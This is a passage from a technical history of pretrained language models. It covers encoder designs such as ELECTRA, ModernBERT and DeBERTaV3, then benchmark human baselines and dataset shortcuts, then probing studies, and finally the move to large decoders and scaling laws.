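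These comparisons are not exact, because the training texts differed and ELECTRA used a more elaborate output layer for question answering than BERT did. On GLUE, Clark's retrained BERT baseline averaged 87.2, below the 87.9 of a RoBERTa model trained with slightly less computation, so that baseline was probably not fully tuned. ELECTRA averaged 89.0, so its real advantage on GLUE may be closer to one point than two.

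### How many tokens to hide

A simpler way to get more predictions from each sequence is to hide more tokens than Devlin's compromise of 15%. According to *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), Alexander Wettig and colleagues found in 2023 that the best rate is 20% for base-sized models and 40% for large ones. The usual explanation is that a model learns most from tasks that match its ability, and a larger model can predict hidden tokens from less context.

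Two teams have acted on this finding, with little evidence of their own. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) used a 30% masking rate for both sizes of its encoder, ModernBERT. Le Breton and colleagues raised the rate from 15% to 20% and replaced every chosen word with a mask token, instead of swapping some for random words and leaving others unchanged. The average GLUE score fell by 0.7%. They kept both changes because they expected harder training to help larger models trained for longer, but they lacked the resources to test this.

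### Separating content from position

BERT adds position vectors to its word embeddings, so the same numbers represent both a word and its position. DeBERTa (2021) computes attention from separate content and position information. DeBERTaV3 also replaced masked-word training with ELECTRA's task.

ELECTRA's generator and discriminator share one table of token embeddings, which raised its GLUE score from 83.6 to 84.3 in Clark's tests. But the two networks learn different tasks and can push the same embedding in different directions. DeBERTaV3 still shares the table but prevents these conflicting updates (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025, *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*).

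DeBERTaV3 had the best GLUE scores of its generation, but it is slow. In Warner's tests on one consumer GPU, the base model processed 70,000 tokens a second, compared with 180,000 for BERT base. It also needed so much memory that its largest batch was about a fifth the size of BERT's.

### Encoders since 2024

ModernBERT applied to encoders the larger datasets and faster code that developers of text-generating models already used. It comes in two sizes, with 149 and 395 million weights, and accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. Its training text includes programming code and scientific papers. The model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, then on 300 billion more in sequences of up to 8,192, without the next-sentence task. It encodes positions by rotating the query and key vectors, and limits attention to short windows in two thirds of its layers.

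The total of 2 trillion tokens is about what the longest RoBERTa run processed in 2019, but RoBERTa went through a much smaller collection dozens of times. Training the base model took about ten days on eight GPUs, less than a tenth of RoBERTa's GPU time, though on newer chips.

GPUs usually process texts in batches of equal length, so most encoders pad shorter texts with empty tokens, which wastes computation. ModernBERT also saves computation by joining texts of different lengths end to end and blocking attention between them. On texts of varying length, the base model processed 147,000 tokens a second, compared with 90,000 for BERT base. When every text had 512 tokens, so none needed padding, BERT base was faster, at 180,000 tokens a second to ModernBERT's 148,000.

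NeoBERT, released in 2025, has 250 million weights in 28 narrow layers and a context length of 4,096. Its developers trained ten models in sequence, each adding changes to the one before. Replacing Wikipedia and books with RefinedWeb, a web collection of 600 billion tokens, raised the GLUE average by 3.6%, and doubling the number of weights raised it by 2.9%. A newer tokenizer lowered it by 2.1%. Joining texts to reduce padding lowered it by 2.8% when attention between them was not blocked, so the texts need to be kept separate.

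The smaller effects are uncertain because each step was a single pretraining run, and Sellam and colleagues had shown that repeated runs of BERT differ. The gain from new text is also much larger than Liu's team measured, possibly because NeoBERT's test used a small model that had trained only on Wikipedia and books.

The table lists GLUE scores averaged over the development sets of eight tasks. It includes the 150-million-weight encoder from Ettin, a 2025 family of matched encoders and decoders.

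| Model | Weights (millions) | GLUE average | Tokens per second (thousands, 512-token texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 110 | 84.7 | 180 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 | 86.4 | 180 |
| ModernBERT base | 149 | 88.4 | 148 |
| Ettin encoder | 150 | 88.9 | – |
| DeBERTaV3 base | 183 | 88.1 | 70 |
| NeoBERT | 250 | 89.0 | – |
| BERT large | 330 | 85.2 | 54 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 | 88.9 | 42 |
| ModernBERT large | 395 | 90.4 | 52 |
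| DeBERTaV3 large | 434 | 91.4 | 25 |

A modern encoder with 150 million weights now matches RoBERTa large, which has more than twice as many. But small differences in this table mean little, because Warner and colleagues copied the older models' scores from several papers. BERT base, for example, averages 84.7 in this table, 82.2 in Clark's experiments and 79.6 in the original BERT paper, which used the hidden test sets and scored some tasks differently.

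ModernBERT base leads DeBERTaV3 base by 0.3 points and is ahead on four of the eight tasks. For three of those four, Warner's team started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, which helps on small datasets. DeBERTaV3 is ahead on MNLI itself, by 90.0% to 89.1%.

### Training different designs on the same text

ModernBERT's developers did not publish their training data, so its scores alone cannot show whether its design is better. Antoun's team therefore trained a French ModernBERT on the same 275-billion-token collection they had used to train French models with the RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 designs. They fine-tuned each model five times on every task and averaged the scores.

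| Design | Name tagging (F1) | Question answering (F1) | Entailment (accuracy) | Pretraining (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.0 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 2,100 |
| ModernBERT | 92.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 1,300 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 93.4 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 2,700 |

The DeBERTaV3 design was best on all five tasks the team tested, including two that are not in the table. It made only one pass through the text, while ModernBERT processed about 1 trillion tokens. But DeBERTaV3 needed more than seven times as much GPU time per token, partly because its code lacked ModernBERT's method of avoiding padding and its faster attention routines.

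The team also trained a ModernBERT on a larger French collection filtered for quality. Its scores leveled off sooner but ended nearly the same, at 81.1 on question answering and 83.7% on entailment. Antoun and colleagues suggest that extra data may bring diminishing returns or that the benchmarks may no longer distinguish between good models. In some runs ModernBERT failed to learn the question-answering task at all, which never happened with the older designs.

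If the French results carry over to English, ModernBERT's narrow lead on GLUE probably does not come from a better design. The comparison does not show why DeBERTaV3 learns more from each token, because the two models differ in both attention and training task. Warner's team suspects that DeBERTaV3's training task helps with classification but hurts search, where DeBERTaV3 does much worse than the original BERT. They propose training one encoder on both masked words and replaced tokens.

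## 2018–2026: what high scores showed about understanding

In July 2019 RoBERTa scored 88.5 on GLUE, more than the 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman had measured for people two months earlier. The meaning of that comparison depends on how they tested people. They hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test examples.

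The workers beat BERT large by 23.5 points on the small entailment task RTE and by 30.8 points on the pronoun puzzles. They lost by 12.6 points on spotting duplicate questions. BERT had trained on 364,000 examples of that task, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched its labels. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 500 of those examples, its F1 fell from 72.1 to 51.2, below the workers' 59.5. On test examples where all five workers agreed, people's lead over BERT in the GLUE average grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. The human score is therefore a low estimate, and part of BERT's advantage came from learning how labels are applied in each dataset.

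GLUE also came with a set of entailment pairs that experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation. This set does not count towards the average GLUE score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best models scored 0.42 on it and people scored 0.80, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. This gap remained even after the average score had passed the human estimate.

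### SuperGLUE

Wang's team responded with a harder benchmark. They collected about 30 proposals and kept eight tasks that people could do without special training but that a BERT-based system did badly. One task, with only 400 training examples, gives a system a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. People got every test question right, and BERT large got 70.6%. On pronoun puzzles BERT scored 64.3%, slightly below the score for always giving the most common answer. Across all eight tasks, BERT averaged 69.0, BERT with extra training on related datasets 71.5, and people 89.8.

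Wang and colleagues expected the gap between models and humans on SuperGLUE to be hard to close. Google's T5 came within a point of the human score in October 2019. In January 2021, about 20 months after SuperGLUE's release, an ensemble of Microsoft's DeBERTa models passed the human score with 90.3.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) questions SuperGLUE's human baseline. It points out that four of the human scores came from earlier papers with their own methods, and that the estimates made for SuperGLUE used samples of 100 test examples. At 90% accuracy, chance alone typically moves a score on 100 examples by about 3 points. Averaged over eight such tasks, the uncertainty is still about 1 point, twice DeBERTa's lead over the baseline.

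Both benchmarks were presented as tests of general-purpose language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that this framing makes success on a few tasks look like progress towards understanding as a whole. Whether high scores reflect such progress depends on how the models arrived at their answers, which several teams had begun to investigate while GLUE was still a useful test.

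### Clues left by annotators

To build SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three hypotheses about it, one for each label. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis says there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one says the woman is selling the sticks to support her family, and the contradictory one says she is "not taking money" for them.

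The worker wrote each hypothesis by an easy recipe, making a detail vaguer, adding a purpose, or putting in "not". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how much these habits reveal about the labels by training a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier could not reason about how the two sentences were related, yet it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%.

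Words like "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, and so did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. Words like "outdoors" and "animal" pointed to entailment. Both appear in the sample answer in SNLI's instructions to workers, "There are animals outdoors." Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

The team then divided each test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and wrong (hard), and tested three full models on both. Parikh's attention model scored 84.7% on all of SNLI, 92.4% on the easy part and 69.4% on the hard part. On MNLI it scored 85.3% on the easy part and 55.8% on the hard part. Guessing gives about 33%, so the models were using more than clues in the hypothesis, but their overall scores overstated how well they could judge entailment. Deleting the easy examples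 doesn't solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

### Relying on word overlap

Gururangan and colleagues also found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could learn from this that overlapping words mean entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set to detect models that take this shortcut. It includes examples where each of three versions of the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

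| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is made of | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| consecutive words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

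HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which are real entailments. BERT base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored about 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it was nearly perfect when the answer was entailment, but scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when it was not. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older models did even worse on the word-overlap pairs. Crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers' errors were split evenly between the two answers, so people were probably not using the shortcut of treating word overlap as entailment.

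McCoy's team blamed mostly the training data. Among MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. Other researchers had shown that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, so it probably could tell who called whom, but training on MNLI did little to make it use this ability when judging entailment. BERT did very well on HANS after 30,000 HANS-like pairs were added to its training data, which supports this view. Its MNLI accuracy did not suffer (84.4% with the added pairs, 84.1% without).

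BERT might have memorised the sentence patterns, so McCoy and colleagues also withheld some patterns from the added data. BERT handled new sentences beginning with adverbs like "probably" well. But when the only passive examples in the added data were invalid inferences, it got every valid inference from a passive sentence wrong, because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

### When one word gives away the answer

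In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system is given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised when BERT large reached 77% in the best of 20 runs on a task that asks which of two statements completes an argument. That was three points below people without training, and the task requires knowledge, for example about search engines and monopolies, that the dataset doesn't supply. Niven and Kao found that in the 64% of examples where exactly one statement contains "not", choosing that statement is right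 61% of the time. When BERT was given only the two statements, without the argument, it reached 71% in its best run.

Reversing the claim, for example to "Google is a harmful monopoly", makes the other statement the right answer. Adding a reversed copy of every example therefore makes each word equally common in right and wrong answers. On this balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its runs averaged 50%, the same as guessing.

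Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes this fine-tuned model, but the training set had only 1,210 examples and a strong cue, so the experiment doesn't show what BERT would have learned from more data without the cue.

### Training on shuffled words

To test whether pretraining teaches grammar, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the words within every sentence of RoBERTa's books and Wikipedia text, which destroyed most of the grammar. They pretrained RoBERTa base on the shuffled text and fine-tuned it on normal sentences. As controls, they trained one model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, and another on normal text but without position vectors.

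| Pretraining | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Paraphrases with swapped words (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 92.5 | 73.6 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 82.6 | 89.1 | 68.5 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn at random | 71.9 | 66.9 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 63.4 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 57.2 |

Shuffling the words in the pretraining text lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points, while replacing them with random words lowered scores by 18. So most of the benefit of pretraining, at least on these tasks, came from learning which words occur together in sentences. Models can learn much of the word order the tasks need during fine-tuning. English word order may also carry less information than it seems to. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) shuffled the input of GLUE tasks and found that scores dropped on nearly all of them, but the drop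 was small or absent if a language model first predicted the original order.

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shuffled models had not lost word order completely. Sinha's team had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in order. Short sentences also often keep some original neighbours by chance. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's vectors could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence about 65% to 72% of the time, compared with about 81% for the normal model and 50% to 53% for the model without position vectors.

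The choice of tasks mattered even more, and it partly explains the small loss on GLUE. On a group of harder tasks, most of them from SuperGLUE, shuffled pretraining lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points. One of the group's pronoun puzzles contains the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Either name could fill either role, so working out who "he" is requires knowing who explained the theory to whom, which depends on word order.

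### Which problems persist

Newer entailment data still contains the kind of clues that earlier models exploited. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had large language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers, and classifiers that saw only the hypotheses still did well. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that language models leave similar clues.

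*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that models could still use the old clues in SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis was most confident about contradictions, with an average confidence of 0.84, and its strongest signs of contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The paper's remedy gives less weight in training to examples that such a model can already solve. Removing it lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points, but SNLI's test set contains the same clues as its training set, so using them would hardly lower a model's score.

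The HANS, argument and word-order results come from fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and older networks on particular datasets, so they are not evidence about the much larger models of 2025 and 2026. In McCoy's retraining experiment, a modest change to the training data removed most of the HANS failures in BERT itself, so the larger models may not share them.

### What researchers found inside BERT

Some teams studied BERT's mistakes, and others looked for grammar in its vectors. Linguists describe a sentence's structure as a parse tree, in which links connect each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on this work, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". This sentence contains the consecutive words "the store was out of food", which is the trap in HANS, but the chef has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was"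 and "store" is four links away.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between BERT's vectors match distances in the tree. They froze BERT and learned a single matrix B so that, for the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of any two words, the number of links between the words comes as close as possible to:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

To recover a tree for a new sentence, they computed all these distances and connected the words by the set of links with the smallest total length. With vectors from layer 15 of BERT large, 82.5% of the links were correct, compared with 77.0% for ELMo's vectors, 59.8% for vectors from an LSTM with random weights, and 48.9% for linking each word to its neighbour. Most of BERT's gain over linking neighbours therefore comes from pretraining. The matrix needs only about 64 to 128 dimensions, which suggests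 that grammar takes up a small part of the vectors.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked at where in the network such information appears. They trained small classifiers on frozen vectors, starting with the bottom layer and adding one layer at a time, and recorded how much each new layer raised the score. On average, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases and links between words, then who did what to whom, and finally which phrases refer to the same thing. Older language systems ran separate programs for these tasks in roughly the same order.

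Individual sentences don't always follow the usual order of processing across layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", classifiers applied to the lower layers first label "toronto" as a city. Once they identify it as the thing that "he" smoked (here, beat), they change the label to an organisation, the sports team.

Attention heads also specialise. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) checked which other word each word attended to most in each of BERT base's 144 heads. In one head, the object of a verb attended most to its verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. In another, words like "the" attended most to their noun 94.3% of the time. A third linked a phrase to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a hand-written rule system. No single head tracked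 grammar as a whole. The best one found 34.5% of all grammatical links, while a classifier that combined all the heads with GloVe vectors found 77%.

### What a probe can and cannot show

These experiments use probes, which are small classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, from a model's frozen vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors may contain information about the property, or the probe may have learned the task itself from the labels. A large enough probe can learn the task with almost any vectors as input.

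In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "bank" might always be 7. Language has no rule behind these labels, and a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity measures the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Probes with a hidden layer learned the random labels nearly as well as real parts of speech, so their high accuracy was weak evidence of what the vectors encoded. Linear probes did almost as well on parts of speech but much worse on the random labels. Hewitt and Manning's probe is also linear, and their comparison with a random LSTM guards against crediting the vectors with what the probe itself learned.

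Sinha and colleagues found that a probe can recover most of a parse tree even from a model that could not have learned any grammar from its text. Their probe, a small neural network, found 80.4% of the links from the normal model's vectors and 74.2% from those of a model trained on random words. They then used a test that needs no trained probe, hiding the verb in a sentence and comparing the probabilities each model gave to its singular and plural forms. The normal model preferred the right form 91.2% of the time, the random-word model 65.4% and the shuffled-word model 59.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

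A probe also can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds, as Tenney and colleagues say about their own results. For example, fine-tuned BERT very likely had the information it needed to handle swapped subjects and objects in HANS, but it did not apply that information and scored 0%.

### Attention as explanation

Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to a vector, but a large weight doesn't always mean a large influence on BERT's predictions. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separator token, which has no meaning. Clark's team calculated how much changes in this attention would affect the predictions and found almost no effect. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply, for example when the head that links objects to verbs processes a word that isn't a noun.

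Earlier in 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had argued more generally against reading attention weights as explanations. In LSTM classifiers with one attention layer, shuffling the attention weights after training often barely changed the output. They could also construct very different weights that led to the same prediction. They argued that if a film review gets the same label whether the weight is on "dreadful" or on "the", the weights don't explain the label.

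Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the attention weights separately for each example while holding the rest of the network fixed, which doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce the adjusted weights. They trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. These weights were less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler classifier, so the original weights had captured something about the task. On some datasets, though, a model with equal weights for every word did just as well, so attention could not explain anything there.

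Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a single reason for a prediction, with no equally good alternatives, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that a prediction can have several plausible explanations. Neither team tested BERT, where 144 heads and the residual connections make the path from a weight to a prediction much longer. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of BERT research, concludes that grammar can be recovered from the token vectors but is not directly encoded in the attention weights.

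### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no score or probe could show that a model like BERT understands language, because it learns only from text. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, in particular what the speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the forms, so they concluded that a model trained on it alone has no way to learn meaning.

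Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It knows nothing about the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and reply in one person's place. It can handle small talk. But when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't work out useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks. In a second example, a model trains on all the Java code on the internet, without any inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program.

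One objection is that text contains a great deal of information about the world. People describe bears and how to fight them with sticks, and programmers write down what their code returns. Bender and Koller accept part of this. They say that code that includes tests with expected results contains more than form, and that a model could learn some meaning from it. Their claim therefore doesn't cover models that also train on images or on the results of running code.

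Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts, rather than from what it refers to. "Unicorn" has a meaning although unicorns don't exist, and someone who has never seen a uranium atom can still reason about uranium. A language model could have such meanings if its internal states stand in the right relations to each other. Researchers can't determine whether they do from the model's training text, architecture and training task, so they have to examine the states.

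The two sides therefore disagree about whether meaning requires a link to the world or whether that link is only one useful part of it, and no benchmark can decide that. Probing is still relevant on Piantadosi and Hill's view, because the trees in BERT's vectors are relations of the kind they describe, though grammatical ones. The evidence for relations of meaning was weaker at the time. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) found that vectors from models such as ELMo and BERT improved clearly on context-free vectors in tasks about grammar, but only slightly in tasks about meaning.

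## 2019–2026: why the largest models came to be trained left to right

In the summer of 2019, models trained on masked text led the GLUE and SQuAD benchmarks. Controlled comparisons also favoured them, including one in which Devlin and colleagues found masked training better than left-to-right training on every task they tried. Three years later, most of the largest language models were decoders trained to predict the next token, like the GPT model that BERT had beaten. In the meantime, researchers had gone from fine-tuning a separate copy of a model for each task to wanting one model that could carry out any task a user described in writing.

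### Every task as text

BERT needs a different output layer for each kind of task, and it cannot easily write a translation or a summary. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google removed both limits in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) by having one model, T5, write every answer as text. The input begins with the name of the task. For "translate English to German: That is good." T5 should write "Das ist gut." For an MNLI pair it writes "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and for sentence similarity a number such as "3.2". The loss is always the cross-entropy on the tokens of the answer.

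T5 has an encoder and a decoder, and its pretraining adapts BERT's task so that the decoder generates the hidden text. Pretraining hides 15% of the tokens and replaces each hidden stretch with one numbered placeholder. For the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the encoder might receive "Thank you (1) me to your party (2) week", and the decoder would have to generate "(1) for inviting (2) last".

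Before settling on this design, the team compared it with a plain decoder, which takes the input and the answer as one sequence, and with a prefix model. A prefix model is a decoder whose mask lets all the input tokens attend to each other, as in an encoder, while each answer token can attend only to the input and to earlier answer tokens. The team pretrained each design on masked text and on next-token prediction, then fine-tuned it. The SQuAD column counts only exact matches.

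| Design | Pretraining | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | masked text | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Encoder-decoder | next token | 79.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Prefix model | masked text | 81.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Prefix model | next token | 79.7 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| Plain decoder | masked text | 74.7 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| Plain decoder | next token | 73.8 | 53.8 | 56.5 |

The plain decoder did much worse than the other two designs. When trained to predict the next token, it scored only 3.5 points higher on SQuAD than an encoder-decoder with no pretraining, which scored 50.3. Letting its input tokens attend in both directions raised its score by 23 points without adding weights. The encoder-decoder has twice as many weights as the other two designs but needs about the same computation, because each token passes through only one of its two halves. A version whose halves shared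 their weights scored 82.8 on GLUE, so the extra weights explain little of the encoder-decoder's lead.

Raffel and colleagues also tested ways to use four times as much computation. On SuperGLUE, training four times as long raised the score from 71.4 to 74.7. Doubling both the model's size and its training time gave 77.2, and a model four times as large gave 78.0. Averaging four separately trained models gave only 71.7. The team then trained a model with 11 billion weights on about a trillion tokens of web text. It scored 90.3 on GLUE and 88.9 on SuperGLUE. It set records on 18 of 24 tasks, but on none of the three translation tasks.

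*BART*, published by Facebook the same month, pursued the same goal with an encoder that reads damaged text and a decoder that reconstructs the original. Replacing stretches of text with a single mask token worked best of the kinds of damage the team tried. With RoBERTa's text and a similar amount of training, BART came within 0.4 points of RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI. When writing very short news summaries, it scored 22.3 for two-word overlap with the human versions, compared with 16.5 for the best system built on BERT. At the end of 2019, the evidence therefore favored scaling up an encoder-decoder trained on masked text.

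### Tasks as prompts

OpenAI was meanwhile trying to do without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reasoned that web pages contain worked examples of many tasks. One page in their data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French *parfum*. To predict this page well, a model has to predict the translation. The loss for a labelled example is the next-token loss on part of a sequence, so in principle the weights that minimize the loss on whole sequences also minimize it on the task.

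GPT-2, built by Radford and colleagues, is a decoder with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. To get a summary, the team added "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. The summaries scored 21.4 on average for overlap with human ones, while three random sentences from the article scored 21.0. Without the added text, the score fell to 15.0, so the model was responding to the prompt even though it summarised badly. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. On questions about a passage, it reached an F1 of 55, while a fine-tuned system based on BERT came close to the human score of 89. Radford and colleagues called this performance far from usable. They also doubted whether more text and more weights could make up for the inefficiency that BERT had demonstrated in reading in one direction.

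Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested that doubt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They kept the GPT-2 design, trained the model on 300 billion tokens, and then left the weights unchanged. For each task they wrote a prompt containing a few solved examples followed by the new case, and the model predicted what came next. Such a prompt is called few-shot, and one with no solved examples is called zero-shot. When a task offered a choice of answers, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each.

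| SuperGLUE task | BERT large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 examples in the prompt | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause or effect (COPA) | 70.6 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 71.7 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| Entailment, three labels (CB) | 83.6 | 75.6 | 96.9 |
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 69.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.0 | 71.8 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 beat BERT large by 2.8 points with about 520 times as many weights, and T5 remained far ahead of both. GPT-3's weakest results came on tasks that compare two sentences, including WiC, where it did no better than guessing. An encoder suits these tasks because its attention runs both ways between the sentences.

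Judged on accuracy alone, the result did not justify the computation. GPT-3's advantage was that it needed far less labelled data. BERT had trained on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, and GPT-3 overtook its average score with fewer than eight per task. Brown and colleagues argued that having to collect thousands of examples for every new task limits what people can use a model for. They also argued that fine-tuning on narrow data encourages models to learn shortcuts, citing the annotation clues and word-overlap errors that other researchers had found in fine-tuned models. The gains from size were also encouraging, since a version with 13 billion weights got only about half of two-digit additions right and the full model got all of them right.

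### Predicting the value of scale

OpenAI had some reason to expect that a much larger decoder would keep improving. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a power law. With C for the number of training operations and C₀ for a constant:

L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Brown and colleagues extended the curve to 100 times as much computation and found only slight departures from it.

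The number of operations depends on the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. Each token takes about two operations per weight to process and four more to compute the gradient, so:

C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can therefore train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan's team found that the number of weights, N, should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens, D, as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Brown and colleagues applied this finding. One of their smaller models, with 2.7 billion weights, took about as much computation as RoBERTa large but had nearly eight times as many weights and trained on a seventh as many tokens.

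In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset are. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. The best split of compute raises N and D in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. Kaplan's team had used a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of each run, which made training on more text look less useful than it was.

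Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ operations (6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens). At 20 tokens per weight, training a model with N weights takes 120N² operations, so the same compute would train a model with 51 billion weights on 1.02 trillion tokens.

| Use of the same budget | Weights (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
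| GPT-3 as trained | 175 | 300 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| 20 tokens per weight | 51 | 1,020 | 0.093 | 0.178 | 1.96 |

The smaller model should have about 4% lower perplexity and cost less than a third as much to run. DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of a broad set of exam questions correctly, against 60.0% for the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights and used a similar amount of computation in training.

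Both teams fitted their laws to decoders that predict the next token, so the laws are not evidence that encoders scale worse. RoBERTa large processed about 5,900 tokens per weight. If Hoffmann's rule carried over to masked text, which the study did not test, the same amount of computation could have trained an encoder with about 6 billion weights on 120 billion tokens. But companies deciding where to spend millions of dollars had a reliable forecast only for decoders.

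### Six models, one budget

In 2022, BigScience, an international project planning an open model with 176 billion weights, published the most direct comparison of the rival designs. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues trained a plain decoder, a prefix model and an encoder-decoder, each in two versions. One version trained on masked text, and the other predicted the next token. In the second version, the plain decoder made predictions throughout the text, while the other two designs, which attend to their input in both directions, made them only after a randomly chosen point.

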